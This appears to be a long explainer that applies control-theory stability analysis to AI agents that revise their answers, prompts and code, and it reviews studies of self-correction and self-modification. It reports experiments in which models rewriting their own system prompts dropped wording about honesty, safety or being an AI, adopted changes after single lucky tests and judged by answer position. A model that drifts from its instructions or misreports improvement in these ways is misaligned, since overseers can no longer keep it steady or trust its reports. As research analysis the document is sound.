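An agent could have two system prompts. In each round under prompt A, it fixes all existing bugs in its tools and deletes all misleading notes from its memory, but each note causes two new bugs before the agent deletes it. Under prompt B, it also clears both, but each bug leaves two new misleading notes. If the agent starts with one bug and one note and keeps prompt A, it has two bugs after one round and no faults after two. Prompt B alone also removes every fault in two rounds. If the agent alternates between the prompts, starting with A, it has two bugs, then four notes, then eight bugs, then sixteen notes. Keeping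 each prompt for two rounds before switching would remove every fault.

The general remedy is a minimum dwell time between switches. To calculate it, engineers measure the distance from the target with a *Lyapunov function*, V, which shrinks steadily while the configuration stays the same. Different configurations may need different functions, so the measured distance can jump at a switch. Let γ be the rate at which V decays between switches and ν the largest factor by which a switch can multiply it. After a time T with N switches, V is at most ν^N × e^(−γT) times its starting value. V shrinks toward zero if the average time per switch is longer than ln ν / γ, where ln is the natural logarithm.

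João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that the wait between switches only has to be long enough on average. Their condition permits at most N₀ + T/D switches in any period of length T, where D is the *average dwell time* and N₀ allows for a burst of quick switches. A burst raises the limit on V by a fixed factor (8 if ν = 2 and N₀ = 3) but does not change the long-run decay. If the same V suits every configuration, ν is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no limit on how often the system can switch.

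### The stability budget

Eslami and Yu extend this reasoning to an AI agent that controls a physical system and may change its own controller while it runs. They define five levels of agency, each of which includes the abilities of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent may change while running | What keeps the loop stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed rule that is itself stable |
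| 2 | Its parameters and memory | A cap on how fast the parameters change |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses, from a given set | A minimum average dwell time |
| 4 | How its components connect, for example by adding a planner | A limit on how often it reconnects them |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | A single limit on the combined cost of all these changes and of delay |

An agent that rewrites its own tools and workflow would be at level 4 or above.

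Their Theorem 1 covers an agent that adapts its parameters and switches strategies at the same time. It assumes that V decays at a rate of at least γ in every mode when the parameters are frozen. The parameters must stay within a fixed range and change at a speed of at most ρ. These changes can push V back up at a rate of at most Lρ, where L is the sensitivity of V to the parameters. Each switch can multiply V by at most ν. The net rate of decay is then γ − Lρ. If this is positive, the plant converges exponentially to its target whenever

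D > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

The faster the agent adapts, therefore, the less often it can switch strategies if the guarantee is to hold. With a decay rate of 1 per day, an adaptation term Lρ of 0.3 and a jump factor ν of 2, the theorem guarantees stability if the agent keeps each strategy for more than 0.99 days on average.

A separate result by Eslami and Yu accounts for delay as well as switching. They add up the time the agent takes to compute an action, adapt, call tools, switch, rearrange its workflow and revise its goals. If the total never exceeds τ, delay lowers the decay rate by βτ, where β is the reduction per unit of delay.

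All these effects reduce the same decay rate, which is why Eslami and Yu speak of a "stability budget":

γ > Lρ + Mη + βτ + (ln ν₁)/D₁ + (ln ν₂)/D₂

| Term | What it costs | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Lρ | Adapting parameters | L: sensitivity of V to the parameters; ρ: their top speed of change |
| Mη | Revising goals and design | M: sensitivity of V to the design; η: its top speed of change |
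| βτ | Delay | β: cost per unit of delay; τ: largest total delay |
| (ln ν₁)/D₁ | Switching strategies | ν₁: largest jump in V at a switch; D₁: average time between switches |
| (ln ν₂)/D₂ | Rearranging the workflow | ν₂: largest jump in V at a rearrangement; D₂: average time between rearrangements |

With the same decay rate of 1, adaptation subtracts 0.3 and delay subtracts another 0.2. This leaves a margin of 0.5 for switching, so a jump factor of 2 gives a minimum average dwell time of 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.39 days. If slower tools raise the amount subtracted for delay to 0.4, the margin falls to 0.3 and the minimum rises to 2.31 days. If delay subtracts 0.7, no margin remains, and no dwell time is long enough for the guarantee to hold. Rearranging the workflow also reduces the margin. When delay subtracts 0.2, one rearrangement every ten days with a jump factor of 3 reduces the margin by 0.11,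 which raises the minimum average time between strategy switches from 1.39 to 1.78 days.

The theorem behind the full budget is flawed as printed, because two of its assumptions are compatible only if all the parameters and design variables are zero. It assumes that V measures the agent's parameters and design as well as the plant, and that V decays towards zero while the parameters and design are frozen. But a frozen parameter that is not zero keeps V above a fixed positive value.

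Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its V measures only the plant. The same approach repairs the budget, with a V that covers the recent history of the plant and the agent's memory but leaves out the parameters and design. The repaired result guarantees that the plant settles, but not that the agent stops changing. Even in Theorem 1, bounded parameters are an assumption rather than a result. The missing guarantee matters for a self-modifying pipeline because the agent is what overseers want to keep steady.

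### Hysteresis and the simulations

A timer is the simplest way to enforce a dwell time. Another way is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for switching in each direction. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C will not switch rapidly on and off around 20 °C.

In Eslami and Yu's version, a score compares two strategies. The agent adopts one when the score reaches h, adopts the other when it falls to −h, and otherwise keeps its current strategy. The score must change by at least 2h between switches, which takes at least 2h/s if it never changes faster than s. In the example without delay, where the minimum dwell time was 0.99 days, h must be at least about 0.25 if the score changes by at most 0.5 a day.

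The proof requires the score to change smoothly. When a benchmark compares two prompts, noise alone can change the result abruptly between evaluations, and the change may cross the whole hysteresis band at once. Hysteresis would still make needless switches rarer, but only a timer would guarantee a minimum time between switches.

Eslami and Yu simulated a plant with two variables and two control modes, each stable by itself. Without delay, their formula gave a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds. They report the boundary in the simulations as near 1.2 seconds in the text and near 1.35 seconds in a figure caption. Longer delays raised this boundary. In another simulation, frequent switching between two control architectures caused instability, while infrequent switching did not.

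They also tested the whole budget with one stable and one unstable run. The available decay rate was 0.609. With slow adaptation, a dwell time of 4 seconds and a delay of 0.03 seconds, the deductions from that rate totaled 0.39 and the plant settled. With fast adaptation, a dwell time of 0.4 seconds and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the deductions totaled 5.27 and the plant diverged.

The simulations support the claim that delay and switching reduce the same margin. They are much weaker evidence about adaptation, because in the printed equations the adapted parameter responds to the plant but has no effect on it. The unstable run also exceeded the budget more than eightfold, so it does not help locate the boundary.

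Eslami and Yu prove that the plant settles if the remaining margin is positive. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative margin may mean only that the estimate was too cautious. Their theorem therefore does not support their claim that the sign of the margin is a reliable leading indicator of instability.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

An engineer needs values for γ, L, M, β and the jump factors to use the budget, and nobody appears to have measured them for a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such quantities may be hard to bound for decision processes that involve language models. They also note that their condition is conservative, covers a single agent and leaves out misread instructions.

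They add that if one agent adapts parameters, another chooses strategies and a third rearranges the workflow, none of them can check the budget alone. The same would apply to a company where separate teams retrain a model, revise its prompts and supply its tools. Each team could make changes at a rate that seems safe, but their combined changes could still exceed the limit.

The theorems also require a numerical state and a known target, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent receives much of its feedback as text, such as a compiler error or a page of search results. They use the term "feedback blindness" for a failure in which a language model repeats its earlier plan without taking the result into account, which in control terms means that the feedback gain is zero.

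The hardest assumption to meet is that every frozen configuration is stable. For the theorem to apply, the same γ and ν would have to hold for every prompt a meta agent might write, including ones nobody has seen before, whereas an aircraft engineer can test a short list of control modes. Even an unchanged prompt may not keep an agent steady. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent's original task has less influence as other material fills its context.

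If a new configuration is unstable, a dwell time gives its errors longer to grow. An error that grows by 20% a round becomes about six times as large during a compulsory wait of ten rounds. A pipeline that enforces a wait therefore needs a way to return early to a configuration known to work. With that exception, the simple dwell-time rule no longer covers the pipeline, unless early returns are rare enough to satisfy the average dwell-time condition.

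### Treating the model's mistakes as a disturbance

A less demanding approach keeps the language model out of the fast loop. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) favour having a conventional controller steer the machine while the model occasionally changes the controller's targets, limits or settings. They treat the model's response time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings. They treat a hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, as a bounded disturbance.

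The reasoning relies on *input-to-state stability*, which means that a limited disturbance causes only a limited error. For example, if the controller halves the error each round and the model's mistakes add at most 0.1, an error of 0.2 becomes at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a larger error shrinks towards that level. The error therefore stays limited even if the model keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

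Du and Chan call their general version of this argument "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to establish its own assumptions. The main obstacle is that the template needs a limit on the model's mistakes, which Du and Chan conclude is not available in general. A language model can assign high probabilities to wrong outputs, so engineers cannot infer its error rate from those probabilities. Du and Chan also find that researchers have largely not analysed the stability of mode switches triggered by language models.

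A limit on error size that holds with high probability may not be enough for a long-running loop. If each call had an independent 1% chance of an error beyond the limit, the chance of at least one in 500 calls would be over 99%. The system would then have to recover from occasional large errors as well as tolerate small ones.

Self-modification creates another problem because the loop itself now produces the mistakes. Suppose again that the controller halves the error each round, but that a faulty agent makes worse edits, which add back 0.6 of the current error. The next error is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times the last, so the error grows by 10% each round. Treating the mistakes as an outside disturbance would leave out this feedback.

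Protection also depends on the model's role. Du and Chan find the strongest guarantees where a model works offline and engineers verify its output before use, as with LLM4PLC, which writes programs for industrial controllers. RT-2, which directly produces a robot's actions, has essentially no formal guarantee. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding usually has no separate, certified controller beneath it, so it is closer to RT-2 in this respect, even if its edits are hours apart.

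### Where a theorem could still apply

The dwell-time theorem could apply directly to a pipeline that chooses from a short list of tested configurations. Some quantity, such as the number of known faults not yet fixed, would have to fall at a known rate under each configuration. Someone would need to measure that rate and how much the quantity jumps when the pipeline switches configurations, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as those measurements.

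An agent that writes new configurations has no such list, so the results serve as design rules for it. Its operators can change prompts less often when tools are slow or retraining is under way, and count all kinds of change against one limit. They can also take some simple precautions from the history of adaptive control, which are to limit how far a setting can drift in total, stop tuning when the data are uninformative, and keep a tested version to return to. Wang and colleagues draw a related rule from cybernetics. They recommend a fast loop that holds the agent to its current goal and a slow loop that revises the goal only after the agent has persistently strayed from it.

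These rules give the direction of an adjustment but not its size. For example, an operator whose tools have become twice as slow has good reason to change prompts less often, but cannot work out from the rules whether to wait a day or a month between changes.

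## How can gain and oscillation be measured in a language-model loop?

The stability budget still lacks measured values for language models, but researchers have measured the gain of the answer loop, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, often several times. They can run this loop thousands of times on questions with known answers.

### Two rates and a resting point

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe revision with two rates. The *error-correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong answers that one round of revision makes right. The *error-introduction rate*, b, is the share of right answers that the round makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before the round, then

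next A = A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × c

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, at a resting accuracy A* = c / (b + c). Subtracting A* from both sides of the equation shows that each round multiplies the gap between A and A* by 1 − b − c. This is the corrective toy model with no delay and a loop gain k of b + c.

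Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and in each round it repairs 5% of its wrong answers and breaks 2% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the first round repairs 10 of the 200 wrong ones and breaks 16 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls to 79.4%. Over further rounds, accuracy approaches 5/7, or about 71%, and each round closes 7% of the remaining gap. After ten rounds, accuracy is about 75.6%.

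Another round of revision helps only if c/b is greater than A / (1 − A), or equivalently, if A is below A*. In the example c/b is 2.5, but it would have to exceed 4 for another round to help at 80% accuracy.

| Accuracy before revision | Ratio c/b needed to break even | Change in one round if c = 5% and b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +1.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | −0.25 points |
| 80% | 4 | −0.6 points |
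| 95% | 19 | −1.65 points |

The same revision behavior can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects all its wrong answers will still become less accurate if it changes more than about 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The rule marks a break-even point, although Liu and Meng call it a stability threshold. Accuracy settles whether or not the rule is met. The two rates are fractions, so k cannot exceed 2 and accuracy cannot diverge. It would overshoot A* only if k were above 1, which would require wrong answers to be corrected more often than right answers stayed right. Individual answers keep changing even after average accuracy settles. At the resting accuracy in the example, each round still breaks about 14 answers in 1,000 and repairs about 14 others.

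### What the measured rates look like

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived the same equation in different notation. They write it as a formula for the accuracy after t rounds:

accuracy after t rounds = A* − α^t × (A* − starting accuracy), where α = 1 − b − c

They estimated both rates from a single round, used them to predict the next few rounds, and compared the prediction with a five-round run. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round.

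The measured α ranged from 0.56, for Llama 3 8B on a programming test, to 0.97, for Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require several facts. The loop gain k therefore ranged from about 0.44 down to about 0.03. With a gain of 0.44, a loop closes half the gap to its resting accuracy in little more than one round. With a gain of 0.03, it needs about 22 rounds, so a five-round run closes only about 15% of the gap and the estimated resting accuracy is mostly an extrapolation.

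Yang and colleagues tested the fixed point more directly by varying the loop's starting accuracy. They gave Llama 3 8B prepared first answers, of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. On each of the three datasets, accuracy converged to the same value from every starting point. The prompt could change that value, however. When they asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned so many right answers on a set of school mathematics problems that accuracy settled below its starting value.

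Liu and Meng tested newer models on two mathematics datasets and one of common-sense questions. They found that an introduction rate below about 0.5% separated the models that could safely revise from those that could not. Revision raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged, while GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (Liu and Meng give the number of models as seven, but these results add up to eight.)

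The 0.5% boundary probably depends on the tasks, because the repair rate needed to break even depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and breaks 0.5% of its right answers needs to repair only 2% of its wrong ones to break even, but at 95% accuracy it needs to repair 9.5%. A rate as low as 0.5% is also hard to measure. If a model breaks none of 500 right answers, its true introduction rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

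In their most useful experiment, they deliberately changed one of the rates by telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before deciding whether to revise it. Its introduction rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The same prompt had almost no effect on models that already broke very few answers, as the two-rate account predicts. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can stop revision from doing harm, but that improving answers substantially requires a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

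Some models cannot check their own answers well enough for this to work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose which of their own answers to revise. They failed to recognise many correct answers, and over several rounds they made more answers wrong than they corrected.

### Why totals are not enough

Measuring the two rates requires recording whether each question was answered correctly before and after revision, because the totals alone don't determine them. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. It might have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or repaired all nine and broken seventeen. If the rates stayed the same in later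 rounds, accuracy would settle at zero in the first case and 92% in the second.

Reitich independently arrived at the same two rates and break-even rule as Liu and Meng, then tested how far the rates can be reused. In one experiment, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

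Small changes in what a model receives can also shift the rates. Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by Mistral to the same prompt, Llama broke 100. An agent's context similarly fills up with tool results and notes, so rates measured in a clean prompt may be too favourable for a long task.

Predictions also become less accurate when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich estimated the rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of difficulty and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of levels and 7.1 points when they were all of one level. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced the larger error to 3.8 points. A pipeline that measures its rates on a test suite and then works on harder tasks would mispredict its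 accuracy in a similar way.

The two-rate model also assumes that only the current state of an answer matters, not how it got there. Reitich checked this by applying two different operations in sequence and comparing the measured outcome with the one implied by their separate rates. On the same sample, the implied probabilities were off by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 13 in one group of tasks. That seems good enough for a rough forecast over two steps, but errors could build up over a long chain.

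Some apparent corrections change only the format of an answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated changes in content from changes in format, such as restating a right answer that the scoring program at first could not extract. In small and mid-sized models, format explained nearly all of the larger gains and losses. For one model with 4 billion parameters, asking for the answer again, with no further reasoning, recovered 63.5% of a set of failed mathematics problems, while a full revision recovered 19.2%. On two multiple-choice tests, however, revision did better than asking again. A correction rate that consists mostly of format repairs is weak evidence of whether a model can find its own mistakes.

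### Counting overshoot and oscillation

Average accuracy can look smooth while individual answers flip back and forth, so oscillation has to be counted answer by answer. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) does this with a system that treats the model as the plant and an error detector as the sensor. The detector has no access to the correct answer. It gives each answer an error score between 0 and 1 that combines the disagreement among five separate attempts, the model's stated confidence and a check that each step of reasoning follows from the last.

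A task counts as an overshoot if the error score rises by more than 0.1 after any revision. It counts as an oscillation if one revision changes the answer and the next changes it back. A convergence judge stops the loop when the error score changes by less than 0.05, and if it detects an oscillation, it returns the version with the lowest error score. The system can also undo a revision that raised the score, and it revises each answer at most three times.

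Wu and colleagues built a test of 440 reasoning tasks, 360 with one planted error and 80 without. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, which two people checked, and also did the revising in the main experiment. The researchers compared their system with a bare request to reconsider and with three published methods. In Self-Refine the model criticises its own answer, in Reflexion it keeps notes on past failures, and in Chain-of-Verification it breaks the checking into smaller questions.

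| Method | Final accuracy | Tasks with overshoot | Tasks with oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Reflexion | 71.9% | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| CyberCorrect without the convergence judge | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

Without any correction, accuracy was 58.4%. Removing the convergence judge lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points, but it more than doubled overshoot and nearly tripled oscillation. Removing only the ability to undo a revision raised overshoot to 15.6% and left oscillation almost unchanged, at 4.2%. The judge therefore seems to limit both overshoot and oscillation, while the ability to undo revisions seems to limit mainly overshoot. With both safeguards, CyberCorrect made 14.7 model calls per task, compared with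 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification.

The overshoot figures are weaker evidence than they look. Wu and colleagues write that nearly one in four corrections under the bare request made the output worse, but they counted the share of tasks in which their detector's error score rose. On 100 tasks, that score correlated at 0.71 with human judgements of error severity, which makes it useful but imprecise. CyberCorrect also uses the score to decide when to stop and what to undo, so the measure probably favours it. The system beat the other methods on two public datasets, and results with Claude 3.5 were nearly as good as with GPT-4, but both models were old by 2026. Wu and colleagues say they use control theory as a design vocabulary and prove nothing about stability.

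A single reversal also doesn't establish oscillation. A loop of at most three revisions is too short to show whether the answer would keep alternating, and some reversals happen by chance. If revision follows the two-rate model, the chance that three successive answers go right, wrong, right or wrong, right, wrong is c × b, whatever the accuracy. With c = 40% and b = 10%, that is 4%, even though such a loop has a gain of only 0.5 and no tendency to oscillate. To show oscillation, an experiment would have to find more reversals than the model predicts and rule out that a few borderline questions account for the excess.

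Longer cycles do occur in programming. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models searched a program for bugs, fixed what they found and searched again until they reported none. Some runs fell into cycles of fixing "pseudo-bugs", which the model reported although nothing was wrong. These cycles were more frequent when the model made small separate changes than when it rewrote the whole file. An internal signal for "buggy code" in the models was active for both real bugs and pseudo-bugs. The fault therefore seems to lie in the sensor, which here is the model's bug detection. If its error reading never reaches zero, the loop keeps running even when each fix is competent.

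### When good feedback has little effect

A loop needs more than a reliable sensor, because the model also has to act on the feedback it receives. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models under almost ideal conditions. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, a second model that knew the right answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. Models were never asked to revise right answers, so the introduction rate was zero by design.

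With b = 0 and any constant correction rate, accuracy should climb towards the level the feedback allows. In the experiment, it rose quickly for two to four rounds and then nearly stopped. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below what Jiang and colleagues estimated a fully receptive model would reach. They also classified the problems that Claude 3.7 had not solved after ten rounds. Depending on the dataset and model version, 63% to 100% of these failures came from the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback, rather than from faults in the feedback or the problem.

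In control terms this is low gain, but a low constant gain would slow progress without stopping it. A plateau suggests that the gain differs between problems. Suppose a model can never repair half of its wrong answers and has a 50% chance per round of repairing each of the others. The measured correction rate is 25% in the first round but under 6% in the fourth, because by then most of the remaining errors are ones the model can't repair. A forecast based on the first round would greatly overestimate later progress.

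Evidence from program repair is consistent with this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten attempts to repair their own programs. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed, so revision mostly fixed programs for tasks the model could already do. About 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed exactly the same for all ten attempts, which means their gain was zero.

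Showing the models the full history of their attempts did not help. About 49% of unrecovered programs never changed, a higher share than without the history, and the recovery rate on the hardest benchmark was 7.5 points lower. Jiang and colleagues had more success when they forced a change by having the model generate 25 answers and discarding any it had already tried. This improved accuracy on every type of task, though not up to the target.

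Better feedback also raises the gain. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME problems with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Training may matter too, since in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over successive rounds of programming feedback, while the others levelled off early. So how soon a loop stalls will probably change as models change.

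### From revising an answer to revising an agent

The paired record also applies to slower loops. A pipeline that edits its own scaffolding can run the same tasks before and after each edit and count repairs and breakages separately. A gate that compares only total scores, like the one in the Infinity Machine, would accept an edit that repaired thirty tasks and broke thirty others. The break-even rule applies too, so the pipeline's edits must break fewer tasks as its agent improves.

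It is harder to estimate how often system-prompt edits do harm than how often answer revisions do. Revising 1,000 answers gives 1,000 fairly separate trials of the same operation, but an edit to a system prompt is a single trial that affects all 1,000 tasks at once, and the next edit may be nothing like it. The estimate therefore requires a record of many edits, not just many tasks.

Revision also has almost no delay, because the model works on its current answer. Its measured gains of 0.03 to 0.44 would be safe in the toy model with a delay of one or two rounds, but 0.44 would be too high with a delay of five. Slower loops need their own measurements of delay. *When to Intervene?* (2026) offers a starting point for measuring it in agents on long tasks. It marks the steps where an error begins, where the agent visibly recognises the error and where the agent recovers. It records recognition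 and recovery separately because an agent sometimes recovers without any sign that it noticed the error.

The largest difference between self-modification and answer revision is that self-modification can change the repair and introduction rates, because it alters the system that makes the next edit. Suppose an agent starts at 80% accuracy, and each round of edits repairs 20% of its failures and breaks 2% of its successes. If those rates held, accuracy would settle at 91%. But if each edit also makes the agent slightly worse at editing, so that the introduction rate (the share of successes broken) rises by one point a round, accuracy peaks at about 83% after two or three rounds, drops below its starting value in the sixth and reaches 70% after the tenth. The introduction rate has already risen from 2% to 3% in the second round, while accuracy is still improving. An overseer who tracks both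 rates could notice the problem before accuracy begins to fall, provided there are enough tasks and edits to distinguish such a small change from noise.

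## Do agents that rewrite their own prompts and code settle down?

Whether an agent that rewrites its own prompt settles down depends largely on its underlying model. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov gave six models tools to edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's message. Each run began with an empty system prompt, and the model chose when to stop.

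In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new version and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or declare that it had converged, which ended the run. Stroganov asked the model to create a better version of itself in some runs and a happier version in others, and set no goal in the rest. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in total, and normally stopped a run after 20 adopted versions.

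| Model | Runs in which the model chose to stop | Average number of versions adopted | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 (22%) | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 (11%) | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. The Claude models stopped under every instruction, but the instruction strongly affected the other four models. Together, those four stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier, and 1 of 12 when told to improve. Most self-improvement pipelines give their agents some version of the instruction to improve.

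### Churn, growth and oscillation

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still did not stop. After about ten versions, the prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words long, so an overseer who tracked only its length would have concluded that the loop had settled. But the wording kept changing. In a typical round of GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the prompt's distinct words were new. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and swapped words in their headings, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", while the model's note described a "remarkable evolution".

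When told to improve, Grok-4 kept adding to a list of values, sometimes adding only a phrase such as "health literacy" in a round. When GPT-5.1 was told to become happier, its prompts grew from about 400 words to as many as 2,813 as it repeatedly added permissions to feel glad or to rest.

Gemini-3 Pro came closest to oscillation. In one happiness run, it gave itself a series of named characters, justifying each by criticising the one before. The Weaver appeared at versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener replaced it in the next version each time. The reason given at version 15 was that a woven tapestry is dead and cannot grow. Each correction created a fault that a later version would correct, so the loop had no stable point.

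Content can also drift while a prompt stays short. In one of GPT-4o's happiness runs, every reference to being an AI had disappeared by the tenth version. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt lost at least one of four groups of words that an earlier version had contained: those for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. These losses don't necessarily reflect a change in values, since the Claude models often dropped words simply by shortening their prompts.

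### Rejection as damping

Rejecting drafts has an effect similar to what engineers call *damping*, which takes movement out of a loop as a shock absorber does in a car. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, so nearly every change it proposed became the starting point for the next round. Opus 4.5 adopted 25 of its 88.

Damping does not fully explain which models stopped. Gemini-3 Pro rejected more than twice as large a share of its drafts as Grok-4 but stopped a third as often. Part of the link between rejection and stopping may also come from how the rejection rate is calculated. If a model tests several drafts, adopts none and then declares convergence, all of those drafts count as rejections, so stopping can raise the rejection rate as well as result from a high one.

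A model's declaration that it has finished is also weaker evidence of settling than a stable fixed point would be. To test for stability, an experimenter would slightly alter the finished prompt, restart the loop and see whether the prompt returned to its earlier form. Stroganov's runs ended when the models declared they had finished, so the runs show that the Claude models stop but not that their prompts would recover from such a change.

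### Were the edits improvements?

A loop can stop in a bad state, so Stroganov also checked whether the edits improved the models' answers. He used 76 comparisons from the improvement runs of five models, leaving out Gemini-3 Pro, which Google no longer offered. In each comparison, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

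| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 apparently made itself worse as its improvement prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. The judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from the earlier prompts.

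The Claude results are weak evidence about whether those models stopped editing at the right time, because most of their wins came from the first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. The Claude models made only three later edits. In the six comparisons that tested these, the edited version did better in two and worse in two, and the other two were inconclusive. Even a first prompt did not reliably help, since across the five models it beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons.

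GPT-4o's result also leaves open whether the answers differed. A judge choosing at random would reverse its choice about half the time when the order of the answers changed. GPT-4o reversed its choice all 20 times, so it must have been responding to position. Any differences between the answers were too small to change that.

Every model also ran one conversation per test and treated the result as decisive. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none in which a model considered that a result might be due to chance. A model that does this may adopt a draft because of one lucky answer, or stop because one conversation happened to go well.

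The experiment covers only prompts, with three runs per condition. Each model tested and judged itself. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the stopping rates may not hold for newer ones. The models also had no outside score to meet, unlike the agents in most self-improvement pipelines.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine does have an outside score, which comes from tests on programming tasks. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the tests. The agent edits the Python code around the model, whose weights stay frozen.

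The system keeps an *archive* of every working agent it has produced, starting with one. Each round begins with a random draw of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance depends on its score, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20%. The system therefore favours agents that solve more tasks but keeps returning to those with few children.

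A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the results of tests hidden from the parent, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, producing a new agent. The new agent first attempts ten programming tasks and goes on to larger sets if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

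After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits included a tool that replaces a single passage without rewriting the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench scaffolding with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

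On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent solved about 14% of both. The best agent's drop illustrates how a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent whose score was partly luck.

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

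| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
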